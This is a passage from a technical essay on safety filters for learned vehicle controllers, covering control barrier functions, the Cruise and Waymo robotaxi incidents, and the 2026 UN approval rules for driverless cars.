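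This works only if some available command satisfies the condition in every state where h is at least zero. A function h with this property is called a *control barrier function*. Until someone has shown that the property holds for the vehicle in question, h is only a candidate control barrier function.

### The limit on acceleration

The gap changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two speeds, so ds/dt = vₗ − v, where vₗ is the leader's speed. The car's own speed changes at its acceleration a. The margin therefore changes at the rate

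dh/dt = vₗ − v − 1.8a

Substituting this into the barrier condition and solving for a gives

a ≤ [(vₗ − v) + α(s − 1.8v)] / 1.8

Suppose the gap is 50 m, the car is travelling at 25 m/s and the leader at 20 m/s, and α is 0.5 per second. The margin is 50 − 45 = 5 m, and the limit is (−5 + 2.5)/1.8, or about −1.39 m/s². The car must brake at least that hard, which is still gentle braking. If it follows the limit exactly and the leader holds its speed, then after four seconds the car is travelling at 21.2 m/s, 39 m behind the leader. It eventually settles at the leader's speed, 36 m behind.

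The choice of α determines how late the car brakes. In the same situation, the car would have to brake at 2.5 m/s² immediately with α = 0.1, but could hold its speed for the moment with α = 1.

### The quadratic program

The supervisor then looks for the permitted acceleration closest to the one the learned controller requested, a_RL:

minimise (a − a_RL)² subject to a ≤ −1.39

This is a *quadratic program*, because the quantity to minimise is a square and the constraint is linear. If the controller requests +0.5 m/s², the supervisor lowers it to the limit of −1.39 m/s². It leaves a request of −2 m/s² unchanged, because that already satisfies the constraint. This correction is a form of projection, and with a single command it amounts to taking the smaller of the request and the limit.

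The program is more useful when a car has several commands and several rules. If the car also steers, each rule permits the combinations of acceleration and steering on one side of a straight line, and the computer finds the nearest combination that satisfies all the rules. Ames and colleagues also included the driver's chosen speed in the program as a goal that the computer may relax, unlike the barrier condition. They simulated cruise control and lane keeping. *Adaptive cruise control* (2015) describes a version running on scale-model cars.

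The constraints are linear only because the command enters the barrier condition linearly. Squires, Odom and Kira (2025) point out in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* that the calculation can become intractable when the command enters nonlinearly, or when the controller works in discrete time steps, as most learning controllers do.

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, combined the method with reinforcement learning on a car-following task. They modelled the unknown parts of the car's motion statistically, so their guarantee during training holds with high probability rather than certainty.

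### Limited brakes and a braking leader

Now suppose the leader is stationary, at the end of a traffic jam. The gap is still 50 m and the car's speed 25 m/s, so the margin remains 5 m. But the limit on acceleration is now (−25 + 2.5)/1.8 = −12.5 m/s², and the car can brake at no more than 6 m/s². The program is *infeasible*, meaning that no available command satisfies it. Even at maximum braking, the car needs 52 m to stop, so it hits the queue at about 5 m/s. This state counts as safe under the 1.8-second rule because h does not include the leader's speed, so h is not a valid barrier function for this car.

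A leader that brakes hard can cause the same problem. In the original example, suppose the leader begins to brake at 8 m/s². The limit starts at −1.39 m/s², because the formula contains the leader's speed but not its braking. As the leader slows, the limit tightens, and after about 1.8 seconds it falls below −6 m/s² and the program becomes infeasible. If the car brakes fully from then on, it still stops about 10 m behind the leader. But a loaded lorry that followed the same limit and could brake at only 4 m/s² would hit the leader at about 8 m/s.

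The usual remedy for both problems is to include braking distances in h, for example by replacing 1.8v with the RSS distance. This makes the required gap longer. With the response time and acceleration from the earlier RSS example and braking at 6 m/s², a car approaching the stationary queue at 25 m/s must stay 69 m away instead of 45 m. The lorry needs 72 m behind a leader that is travelling at 20 m/s and may brake at 8 m/s².

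Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, calculate the margin by simulation instead. At every step, the computer predicts how all the vehicles would brake to a standstill along their routes and takes the smallest clearance during that braking as the margin. As long as the margin is positive, braking is still permitted, so the supervisor always has a command available. In simulations of a roundabout and a junction, their filter prevented every collision, while the existing filters tested alongside it either allowed collisions, lost their guarantee or applied full braking far more often. The filtered cars' median travel time was 14% shorter than that of human drivers in recorded roundabout traffic.

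This method requires every vehicle to broadcast its position, speed and route at each step, with no delay or lost messages, and to move as the model predicts. A car following an ordinary human driver does not receive these broadcasts.

A simpler option is to brake as hard as possible whenever the program has no solution. This is sensible but comes with no guarantee, as Xu and colleagues note of an earlier filter. *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control* (Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues, 2023) addresses the limits of engines and brakes in commercial vehicles, where inertia matters more. Its learned controller chose gears and torque to save fuel, and the paper adds a procedure for cases where the barrier condition requires more than the vehicle can deliver.

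### Delay and noisy measurements

The formula also assumes that the car accelerates or brakes the instant it receives a command. Suppose the response comes half a second late, and the car is accelerating at 2 m/s² when the original example begins. By the time the brakes act, the car is travelling at 26 m/s, the gap is 47.25 m and the margin has fallen from 5 m to 0.45 m. The car must brake at 3.2 m/s² instead of 1.39 m/s².

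If the delay is fixed and known, the computer can predict the state at the moment the command takes effect and apply the limit to that predicted state. But it then has to predict the leader's movement too, and an error in that prediction reduces the margin.

Real cars also respond gradually. When the model includes this lag, the command changes the acceleration only over time, so it no longer appears in dh/dt. Engineers then have to differentiate h a second time, and the second derivative contains the leader's acceleration. The car has to estimate that acceleration from its sensor data, which adds another error. Link Lab's *George Gunter*, a profile of the Vanderbilt researcher, reports that he fitted a model with lag to road-test data and found it more accurate, but that using it meant estimating other vehicles' accelerations.

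Noise in the gap measurement has a more direct effect. If the radar reads 50 m when the true gap is 47 m, the supervisor requires braking at 1.39 m/s² when it should require 2.22 m/s². The simplest remedy is to subtract the largest expected error from every reading, but the vehicle must then always keep that much extra distance. The extra distance becomes large where position estimates are poor, as they often are under water.

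Another remedy, *input-to-state safety*, accepts that the car may sometimes leave the safe set but limits how far. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) applies it to road vehicles. If errors let the margin shrink up to δ metres per second faster than the barrier condition allows, a car that starts in the safe set never has a margin below −δ/α. For example, if the brakes deliver 0.5 m/s² less than the command, δ is 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 m/s, and with α at 0.5 the car can end up at most 1.8 m too close. Designers can tighten the condition to reduce this distance, but the car then brakes earlier even when nothing is wrong.

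### Results from the road

The Vanderbilt group first tested a barrier function in traffic between December 2021 and January 2022. *Experimental testing of a control barrier function on an automated vehicle*, by Gunter, Nice and colleagues, describes the drives, which used a 2021 Toyota RAV4 on roads in Nashville, mostly freeways. A small computer read the forward radar and replaced the acceleration commands on the car's internal network. A trained driver sat ready to take over.

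The supervised controller was a conventional one that held a set speed and ignored other vehicles. Without the supervisor, it would have driven into any slower car ahead. The supervisor calculated a limit from the formula derived above, with a two-second gap and α set to 0.1 per second, and passed on the smaller of that limit and the controller's command.

In 1.9 hours of active control, the car followed another vehicle 106 times. In 55 cases it started too close, for example because someone had cut in, and it got back to a safe gap every time. But the gap also fell below two seconds when nobody had cut in. The smallest such gap was 1.17 seconds, and the largest shortfall was 8.7 m. These violations could not have happened if the model had been exact. Gunter and colleagues attribute them to sensor and actuator errors and delays, and to outside disturbances such as changes in road slope.

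A second test covered 1.17 hours of following other cars in congested freeway traffic. In *Can control barrier functions keep automated vehicles safe in live freeway traffic?*, Gunter, Nice and colleagues (2025) report that the largest shortfall was 3.4 m when the car had started at a safe gap, and that 90% of the shortfalls were under 2 m. The car never came closer than 11.7 m to the one ahead. After another driver had merged and left the gap more than 5 m too short, the car was moving back towards the safe gap more than 98% of the time. The group suspects that the car braked less than the supervisor commanded. The smaller shortfalls do not necessarily mean that the supervisor had improved, because cars drive more slowly in congestion, so the same error in seconds is a shorter distance.

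The low value of α in the first test may explain some of the larger shortfalls, because a low α corrects errors slowly. If the brakes consistently delivered 0.4 m/s² too little, the bound on the shortfall would be 8 m with α at 0.1 and 1.6 m with α at 0.5. A low α does allow gentler braking when another car cuts in. If a car travelling at the same 25 m/s pulls in 20 m ahead, the margin drops to −30 m, and the condition requires it to grow. The car behind must then brake at 1.5 m/s² with α at 0.1, which passengers would barely mind, compared with an emergency stop at 7.5 m/s² with α at 0.5.

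Gunter's dissertation, *Formal Safety and Cyber-Security in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, concludes that barrier functions do not provide formal safety in real traffic but can in practice supervise controllers that would otherwise be unsafe. The road data strongly support the first conclusion, because a single violation from a safe start is enough to show that the proof's assumptions failed. The evidence for the second is limited to about three hours of driving. The first test had no collisions in 106 followings, but even if these were independent, that result would be compatible with a collision rate of nearly 3% per following.

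Much of this should carry over to a learned controller, since weak brakes, radar errors and cut-ins affect the car the same way whichever controller chose the command. But a learned controller may approach the limit more or less often than one that ignores traffic, and frequent corrections could cancel out the smoother driving or fuel savings it was trained to achieve. Measuring this requires road data on how often the supervisor overrides the learned controller and how the car drives during those overrides.

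## Two robotaxi incidents: perception, missing rules and harmful fallbacks

On the Nashville roads, the supervisor's estimate of the traffic was roughly right, and its errors reduced the gap by a few metres. Two robotaxi incidents involved larger errors. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured woman along the street while pulling over to get out of traffic. In autumn 2026, cars run by Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, drove into closed freeway lanes, and one tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic.

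The public record does not show whether a formal action constraint supervised either company's cars. Cruise (2024) published the investigation it had commissioned, including a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, but blacked out most of the section on planning. The published summaries of Waymo's recalls describe what the cars did but include little about how the software works. The incidents therefore can't count as failures of a formal check, but they are good cases for asking what such a check would have done with the same information.

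### The collision in San Francisco

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a woman then entered the crosswalk against the signal. The table combines Exponent's figures with the timeline that Koopman assembled from the investigation (*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, 2024). Times are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

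| Time (s) | Event | Cruise car's speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 2.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 6.0 |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, facing oncoming traffic | 6.7 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 9.7 m/s without braking | 7.9 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; the car is 6.55 m from the point where it will hit her | 8.2 |
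| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering | 8.5 |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her, and its front wheel then runs over her | 8.3 |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her | up to 3.4 |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 6 m further on | 0 |

She landed 0.78 s before impact, and Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if the software had commanded braking by then. It concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman argues from the same figures that the car had time to stop, but that is true only if the software reacted instantly. His criticism of how the car behaved in the preceding seconds is more persuasive.

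While the woman was crossing the Cruise car's lane, the car more than doubled its speed because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. At 4.8 s before impact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan became consistent with a collision. The software compared each path with the Cruise car's own route but did not check whether the two might hit each other.

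A filter that uses reachable sets, like the one for the Aachen junctions, might have slowed the car without predicting any of this. The woman was standing in the next lane and could have turned back, a possibility that Koopman also raises. A car braking at 6 m/s² from 7.9 m/s takes 1.3 s to stop, and in that time a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 2 m. If she could reach the car's path within that time, the filter would have to reject passing her at that speed.

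But the filter would not have guaranteed safety in this collision, because its guarantee depends on an assumed limit on how other road users move. For a pedestrian, the reachable set is computed from a maximum walking or running speed, and that limit no longer held once the Nissan carried her on its bonnet and roof and threw her into the next lane. A slower robotaxi would have had a better chance of stopping, but the proof could not have guaranteed that it would.

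### How pulling over became the harmful act

San Francisco police held the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault for the first collision. A tally of collisions that the robotaxi caused, like the Aachen figures, might leave out the second collision as well. The dragging differs from both collisions because the Cruise car had already stopped before it began.

Cruise's cars had a preset response to a collision that depended on where the impact occurred. The car would make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but after a side impact it would make an "outermost lane stop", moving to the edge of the road. The software located the impact using tracking data from just before contact. By then the woman was so close to the bumper that the lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane. The software placed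 her beside the car and registered a side impact.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have had nowhere to go. But the edge of that lane was labelled wrongly in the software's map, and the car drove off a twentieth of a second after stopping. The software's error about the pedestrian's position contributed to this decision. Exponent found that its failure to classify her consistently as a pedestrian did not, because the collision response treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person.

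The car eventually stopped because her body resisted its movement, making one wheel turn at a different rate from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a vehicle malfunction. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 m. One of its side cameras had her legs in view throughout. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident.

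Such a manoeuvre aims for a state that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman objects that the standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, whatever other risks remain. Stopping at the roadside is usually safer than stopping in traffic, but not when someone is under the car. A formal filter given the same wrong position could have approved the same manoeuvre, since the path ahead would have looked clear. The sensing failed, and the wrong choice of fallback depended on that failure.

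The proof by induction no longer applies after a collision, so designers need a separate rule for what the car does next. Koopman proposes that the car stay where it is until a remote operator has checked the scene. Cruise's operators connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation would have prevented the dragging. Koopman suspects that Cruise preferred to move the car because stranded robotaxis had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic.

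The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

### Closed lanes and a police traffic break

Waymo robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes at least 13 times in spring 2026, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May, according to American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). Waymo suspended freeway driving and recalled its fifth-generation driving system, which was in 3,871 vehicles according to NHTSA (2026), the federal road-safety regulator. The regulator said the software may have missed the closure signs or given priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June,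 according to a copy of the recall data, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

The incursions resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) quotes recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one case, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates this to 5 November, but the three cars may account for the three incidents that the recall documents list for 9 November.

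In a separate incident on Interstate 280, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to get past and moved briefly onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November. Its spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that their freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones despite corrections made after May. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

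Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five metropolitan areas that had them, but kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. On 19 November it filed two recalls, which Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes. The closed-lane recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo attributes the problem to unusual circumstances. As of 30 November it had no software fix, so the cars were staying off freeways.

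The other recall concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November.

### Rules that a distance check leaves out

A check based on braking distances would let a car into a closed freeway lane if there were no vehicle ahead. The lane is still dangerous because workers and equipment may be further along it, and it is off limits even where nobody is working. A filter can enforce the closure only if engineers have written a rule about closed lanes and the perception system reports that the lane is closed.

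Even then, the rule can conflict with others. Suppose a lorry drifts into the car's lane and the only free space is a closed lane. If every rule is absolute, no action passes the filter. If avoiding a collision takes priority, the car may enter the closed lane, but it needs another rule for leaving it. NHTSA's second explanation for the spring incidents suggests a problem of this kind, since cars that had avoided one hazard could continue through the closure at speed.

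Engineers could write the rule for a traffic break in temporal logic:

always (b → (not p until r))

Here b means that a patrol car has begun a traffic break ahead, p that the robotaxi passes the patrol car, and r that the patrol car has released the traffic. A filter could enforce the formula by removing every manoeuvre that leads to p before r. But the perception system has to recognise b from flashing lights and the patrol car's unusual movements. If it never recognises b, the formula is satisfied however the robotaxi drives. Public accounts of the incident on Interstate 280 do not show whether the software failed to recognise the traffic break or had no suitable rule for it.

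The exact wording of a rule can matter too. "Stay stopped while an officer is signalling stop" and "stay stopped until an officer signals go" have the same effect as long as the officer is visible. If a van then hides the officer from the car, only the first rule lets the car move. Waymo did not say in its statement whether its software made this mistake, but the reported collision is consistent with it.

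Adding a rule after an incident does not guarantee that the car will follow it. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 so that its cars would obey the clear traffic rule against passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed, because most of the known violations happened afterwards.

### Carrying uncertainty into the constraint

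Most filters take one estimate of the state, perhaps with a small margin, and treat it as correct. A more cautious design has the perception system supply a set X of all the states that are consistent with its measurements. The filter then admits an action u only if

f(x, u, w) ∈ S for every x in X and every disturbance w within its limits

As before, f gives the next state and S is the control-invariant set. The guarantee now holds despite perception error, as long as X contains the true state. If X contains the true state with 99.9% probability at a given step, the guarantee holds for that step with at least that probability.

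Between measurements, the computer adds to X every state that the vehicle and other road users could have reached. When a measurement arrives, it removes the states that the measurement rules out. A person who disappears from the tracking data therefore stays in X until the sensors have shown that every place the person could be is empty.

This could have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. The Cruise car had just hit something that might be a person, and its sensors had poor coverage near and under the car. X would still have included states with someone under the car, if its motion limits allowed for a car pushing a person along. Pulling over would have been unsafe in those states, so the filter would have kept the car still.

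The drawback is that the car also stops when nobody is under it. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, H the harm of driving off if so, and c the harm of waiting for an operator. Waiting is better when pH > c, or p > c/H. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should wait whenever p exceeds 0.01%. After an impact with an unidentified object, p is probably far higher. Such a rule would seldom hold up traffic, because these impacts are rare. The collision was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles driven by Cruise's cars.

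A car that applied the same caution all the time would lose much more time. It would have to drive very slowly through the city, because any parked van could hide someone about to step out.

On a freeway, the cost depends on how often the perception system raises a false alarm. Suppose a fleet passes 100,000 possible lane closures, of which 100 are real, and engineers can choose between two settings:

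| Setting | Real closures detected | False alarms at open lanes | Closures missed | Needless reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| React only to strong evidence | 95% | 0.1% | 5 | about 100 |
| React to weak evidence too | 99.9% | 2% | 0.1 | about 2,000 |

In this invented example, the cautious setting causes nearly 400 extra false alarms for each incursion it prevents. If the car responds to an alarm by stopping in a live freeway lane, the false alarms could do more harm than the incursions. If it slows down gently, asks a remote operator or takes the next exit, they mostly cause delays. Engineers therefore have to choose the fallback and the alarm threshold together.

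Checking several camera images reduces both kinds of error, but by less than it would if the errors were independent. With independent errors, a detector that misses a sign in 10% of images would miss it in three consecutive images only once in 1,000 times. But if a lorry hides the sign in all three images, the detector misses it in all of them.

The method also fails if X leaves out the true state. The Cruise software concluded that the collision was a side impact and discarded the alternative. A larger margin around the woman's estimated position would have helped only if it had reached under the car. X also cannot include a type of closure or police signal that the engineers' model cannot represent.

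### What a constraint is meant to cover

A defender of formal constraints can reply that they were never meant to cover failures like these. A proof that a car is safe under certain conditions remains valid even if someone finds a case where those conditions did not hold. Koenighofer and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that a shield cannot correct a vision system. Removing the filter because of such failures would also remove its protection in ordinary situations where its assumptions hold.

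The reply is right about the proof. It is most convincing for the missed closure signs, where the failure occurred before any filter could act. It is weaker for the pull-over manoeuvre, because a filter's guarantee depends on always having a safe fallback. The filter's designer has to show that the fallback is safe in the situations that trigger it, including those in which the sensors have just lost track of someone.

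The reply also does not settle who is responsible for the remaining failures. Safety engineers call these failures *functional insufficiencies*, meaning that every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Koopman argues that developers should look for them methodically instead of relying on their own sense of which scenarios are reasonable. Some Cruise staff had called tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic".

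## Approval of driverless cars under the 2026 United Nations rules

Before approving a driverless car, an authority has to decide whether the manufacturer has looked hard enough for failures like those of Cruise and Waymo. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 for this purpose.

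Neither the UN Regulation nor the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) requires a formal action constraint. The law firm Sidley Austin notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft GTR mandates no specific technology and sets no numerical performance limits. The manufacturer must instead argue, with evidence, that its automated driving system (ADS) is free from unreasonable risk. A proof about a safety filter can support part of that argument.

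### Two legal routes

The two instruments have largely parallel technical requirements but different legal effects.

Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which an authority in one country approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheeled vehicles. According to the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of the notification on 30 July 2026. It would then enter into force the same day, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a figure of roughly one month, which does not match this procedure.

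The June vote established GTR No. 26 under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States and China. The regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of a GTR into national law. A party that cannot do so gives the World Forum its reasons in writing.

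### What the car has to do

The general standard requires an ADS to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car manufacturers in the United States, quotes this and several other requirements from the January 2026 draft of the GTR. The table compares some of the draft requirements with what a safety filter could contribute. Negotiators amended the fallback and data-recording provisions of Regulation No. 185 before its adoption, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

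| Situation | Draft requirement | What a filter could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | The ADS "shall comply with traffic rules" | It can enforce the rules that engineers have formalised, if the sensors recognise when they apply |
| Normal driving | Its driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions" | A proof of this, under stated assumptions |
| Critical situation | If a collision is unavoidable, the ADS "shall aim to mitigate its severity" | Nothing from the proof, because the car has left the safe set |
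| After a collision | "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" | It can reject every command to move |
| Failure, or leaving the operational design domain | Reach a "mitigated risk condition" where necessary | A proof that the path to the stopping place is clear, but not that the place is suitable |

The ban on causing collisions resembles legal safety, the standard that the Aachen filter met in simulation. The Alliance objects that such a ban is absolute, even though sensors can be blocked and cars need distance to stop. It would prefer a requirement to avoid unreasonable risk. A proof can support an absolute claim, but only while the sensors and brakes work as assumed.

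The draft also requires driverless cars to avoid "unreasonable disruption to traffic flow", according to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation. The fully filtered Aachen controller seldom reached its goal, so it would have had trouble meeting this requirement.

The rule about staying put after a collision is easy to formalise:

always (c → (not m until d))

Here c means that the car has registered a collision, m that it moves, and d that a police officer or other road safety agent has directed it to move. The rule applies whatever the point of impact, so it would have kept the Cruise car still even though the software misjudged that point. The Alliance points out that help may be slow to arrive in some parts of the United States, so the car might block a road until then.

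For other failures, the rules are less specific. A car that cannot continue should reach what the UN calls a *mitigated risk condition*. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the car should end up "fully stopped with parking brake applied". It might stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space. The requirements set out when the car must reach this condition but not how, so the manufacturer has to justify its choice for each situation.

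In April, the engineering society SAE noted a gap in the reporting rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A manufacturer must report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but the same provision does not cover a car that reaches one in an unsafe place or conflicts with other road users on the way there. A bad choice of fallback that injured nobody could therefore go unreported.

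### What the manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer must first run a *safety management system*, a set of procedures and responsibilities for finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicles leave service. Auditors examine this system, as TÜV SÜD did for Mobileye.

Second, the manufacturer has to test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and show that the tests are credible. For simulations, it has to know where the results differ from reality. For example, a manufacturer whose simulated traffic only replays recorded movements would have to explain how this affected the collision rate. The Alliance complains that the draft covers even the qualifications of individual simulation staff but doesn't define how much validation is enough.

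These results go into the safety case, which also describes the system and its operational design domain. An independent reviewer examines the safety case, the authority assesses it, and countries may run their own confirmatory tests.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles. Consumer Reports describes three levels of reporting: prompt reports of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant ones, and periodic reports on wider trends. Each vehicle also needs a data recorder. Under recommendations summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the recorder logs when the ADS switches on or off, leaves its operational design domain or starts a fallback. It also stores the vehicle's movements and sensor information around events such as collisions.

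An amendment proposed in May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), specifies camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. If the Cruise car had recorded only this interval around the impact, the images would have shown the car starting to pull over but not the last 1.8 seconds of the dragging.

### A worked safety case

Suppose a manufacturer seeks approval for a car with a learned planner and a safety filter. The car's operational design domain is dry city streets at speeds up to 15 m/s (54 km/h). The top claim in its safety case is that the car collides with something ahead of it at most once per million miles. That limit is invented for this example, and a real safety case would need many more claims, such as claims about side impacts and passengers.

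| Subject | Claim | Evidence | Settled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | If the assumptions hold, no action that passes the filter leads to a collision | Proof by induction, checked by a computer | Proof |
| Assumption about the brakes | The car can always brake at 6 m/s² on dry roads | Brake tests with worn tyres, hot brakes and a full load | Tests |
| Assumption about others | Road users stay within the limits on speed, braking and turning used in the proof | Traffic recordings from the streets in question, then monitoring in service | Tests |
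| Filter software | The program carries out the check in the specification | Formal verification of the code | Proof |
| Filter timing | Every result arrives within 0.1 s | Worst-case timing analysis and load tests on the car's own processor | Analysis and tests |
| Sensing | Position errors stay under the margin, and the system does not miss a road user who matters | Comparison with independent reference sensors, in all permitted light and weather | Tests |
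| Fallback path | A stored stop is always available, and its path is clear | The same induction proof | Proof |
| Fallback state | Standing still is acceptable wherever the car might do it | Hazard analysis, map checks, and trials with dummies beside and under the car | Analysis and tests |

The proofs show that a collision can happen only if at least one of the other claims is false at the time. This gives a limit on the collision rate:

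collision rate ≤ r(brakes) + r(others) + r(timing) + r(sensing) + r(fallback)

Each r is the number of times that claim fails per million miles. The limit holds even if the failures are connected, for example if low sun blinds the car's cameras and also makes other drivers brake late. The manufacturer might allow 0.5 failures per million miles for the claim about sensing, 0.2 for the claim about other road users, and 0.1 for each of the remaining three, which adds up to one.

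By the 3/n rule, showing that sensing fails at most 0.5 times per million miles takes six million miles without a failure. Showing directly that the car meets the top claim would take only three million miles without a collision. So the proof doesn't necessarily reduce the mileage, but it lets engineers measure each failure rate separately and often more safely. They can test brakes on a rig and record sensing errors from a car with a human driving. Most sensing errors don't cause a collision, so a manufacturer that can show what fraction do may be able to accept a higher error rate.

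The proof also helps when the manufacturer retrains the planner. A UN document on artificial intelligence in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version that must be validated again. The proof in this example makes no assumption about the planner, so it remains valid. The manufacturer would still have to test whether the new planner follows traffic rules and whether it takes the car into situations where the sensors perform worse. If it retrained the perception system, it would have to repeat the sensing tests.

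The example requires a separate planner and perception system. Some newer cars use one neural network for the whole task, from camera images to driving commands. A paper from Japan for the October 2026 meeting, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, warns of limited visibility into how such systems make decisions and difficulty finding the causes of accidents. A filter could still check the network's commands, but it would need its own information about the surroundings.

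### What four standards contribute

Manufacturers can take the structure of such an argument from existing documents. Four cover different parts of it. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* describes a fifth, ISO/TS 5083:2025, which gives general guidance on designing and validating automated driving systems.

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, deals with faults such as a broken sensor, a software bug or a failed processor. Engineers list the hazards and give each a level from A to D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could control it. Level D requires the most rigorous development. In a car with no driver to take over, unintended acceleration towards a pedestrian would almost certainly be level D.

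Nobody knows how to develop a large neural network to level D in the usual way, but the standard allows engineers to split a requirement between two redundant parts. A level D requirement can become two level B requirements, one C and one A, or one D and one that needs only ordinary quality management. The last option suits a car with a filter, because the filter must meet the level D requirement and the planner needs no safety level for this hazard. Two level B requirements would be much harder to justify, because each part must satisfy the safety requirement on its own, and engineers cannot show that the planner does.

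The planner and the filter must also be independent. If the same perception network supplies both, both fail when it misses a pedestrian. The perception network must then meet level D itself, or the filter needs a separate source of information, such as radar. The manufacturer must also show that a fault in the planner cannot corrupt the filter's memory or take up its computing time.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers functional insufficiencies like those in the Cruise case and, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes, foreseeable misuse. Under the standard, engineers identify situations that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from known ones, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. In the worked example, the standard applies mainly to sensing, the behaviour of other road users and the fallback state.

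ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to components that use machine learning. It covers their requirements, the selection and checking of their training data, their evaluation, and monitoring after release. Little of this applies to a filter written as ordinary software, but a manufacturer would have to show that the perception network's training and test data include enough people lying down, partly hidden or wearing unusual clothes.

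UL 4600, an American standard now in its third edition (2023), covers the whole safety case. Koopman, its main author, describes it as a guide to what such a case should include. It lists many hazards, pitfalls and types of evidence that the manufacturer must address or explain leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment. It sets no pass mark for safety, so a manufacturer can follow it and still have to persuade an authority that the remaining risk is low enough.

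### Proof and mileage

An alternative is to let the cars drive and count the crashes. This tests everything at once, including hazards nobody thought of, but serious crashes are so rare that the cars must drive an enormous distance to give enough data.

If a fleet has fatal crashes at an average rate of λ per mile, and these happen independently, its chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). Setting this to 5% gives λm = 3.0, which is where the rule of three comes from. NHTSA estimated about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2024. Fatal crashes are slightly rarer than deaths, because some kill more than one person, so take λ as 1.1 per 100 million miles:

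m = 3 / (1.1 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 270 million miles

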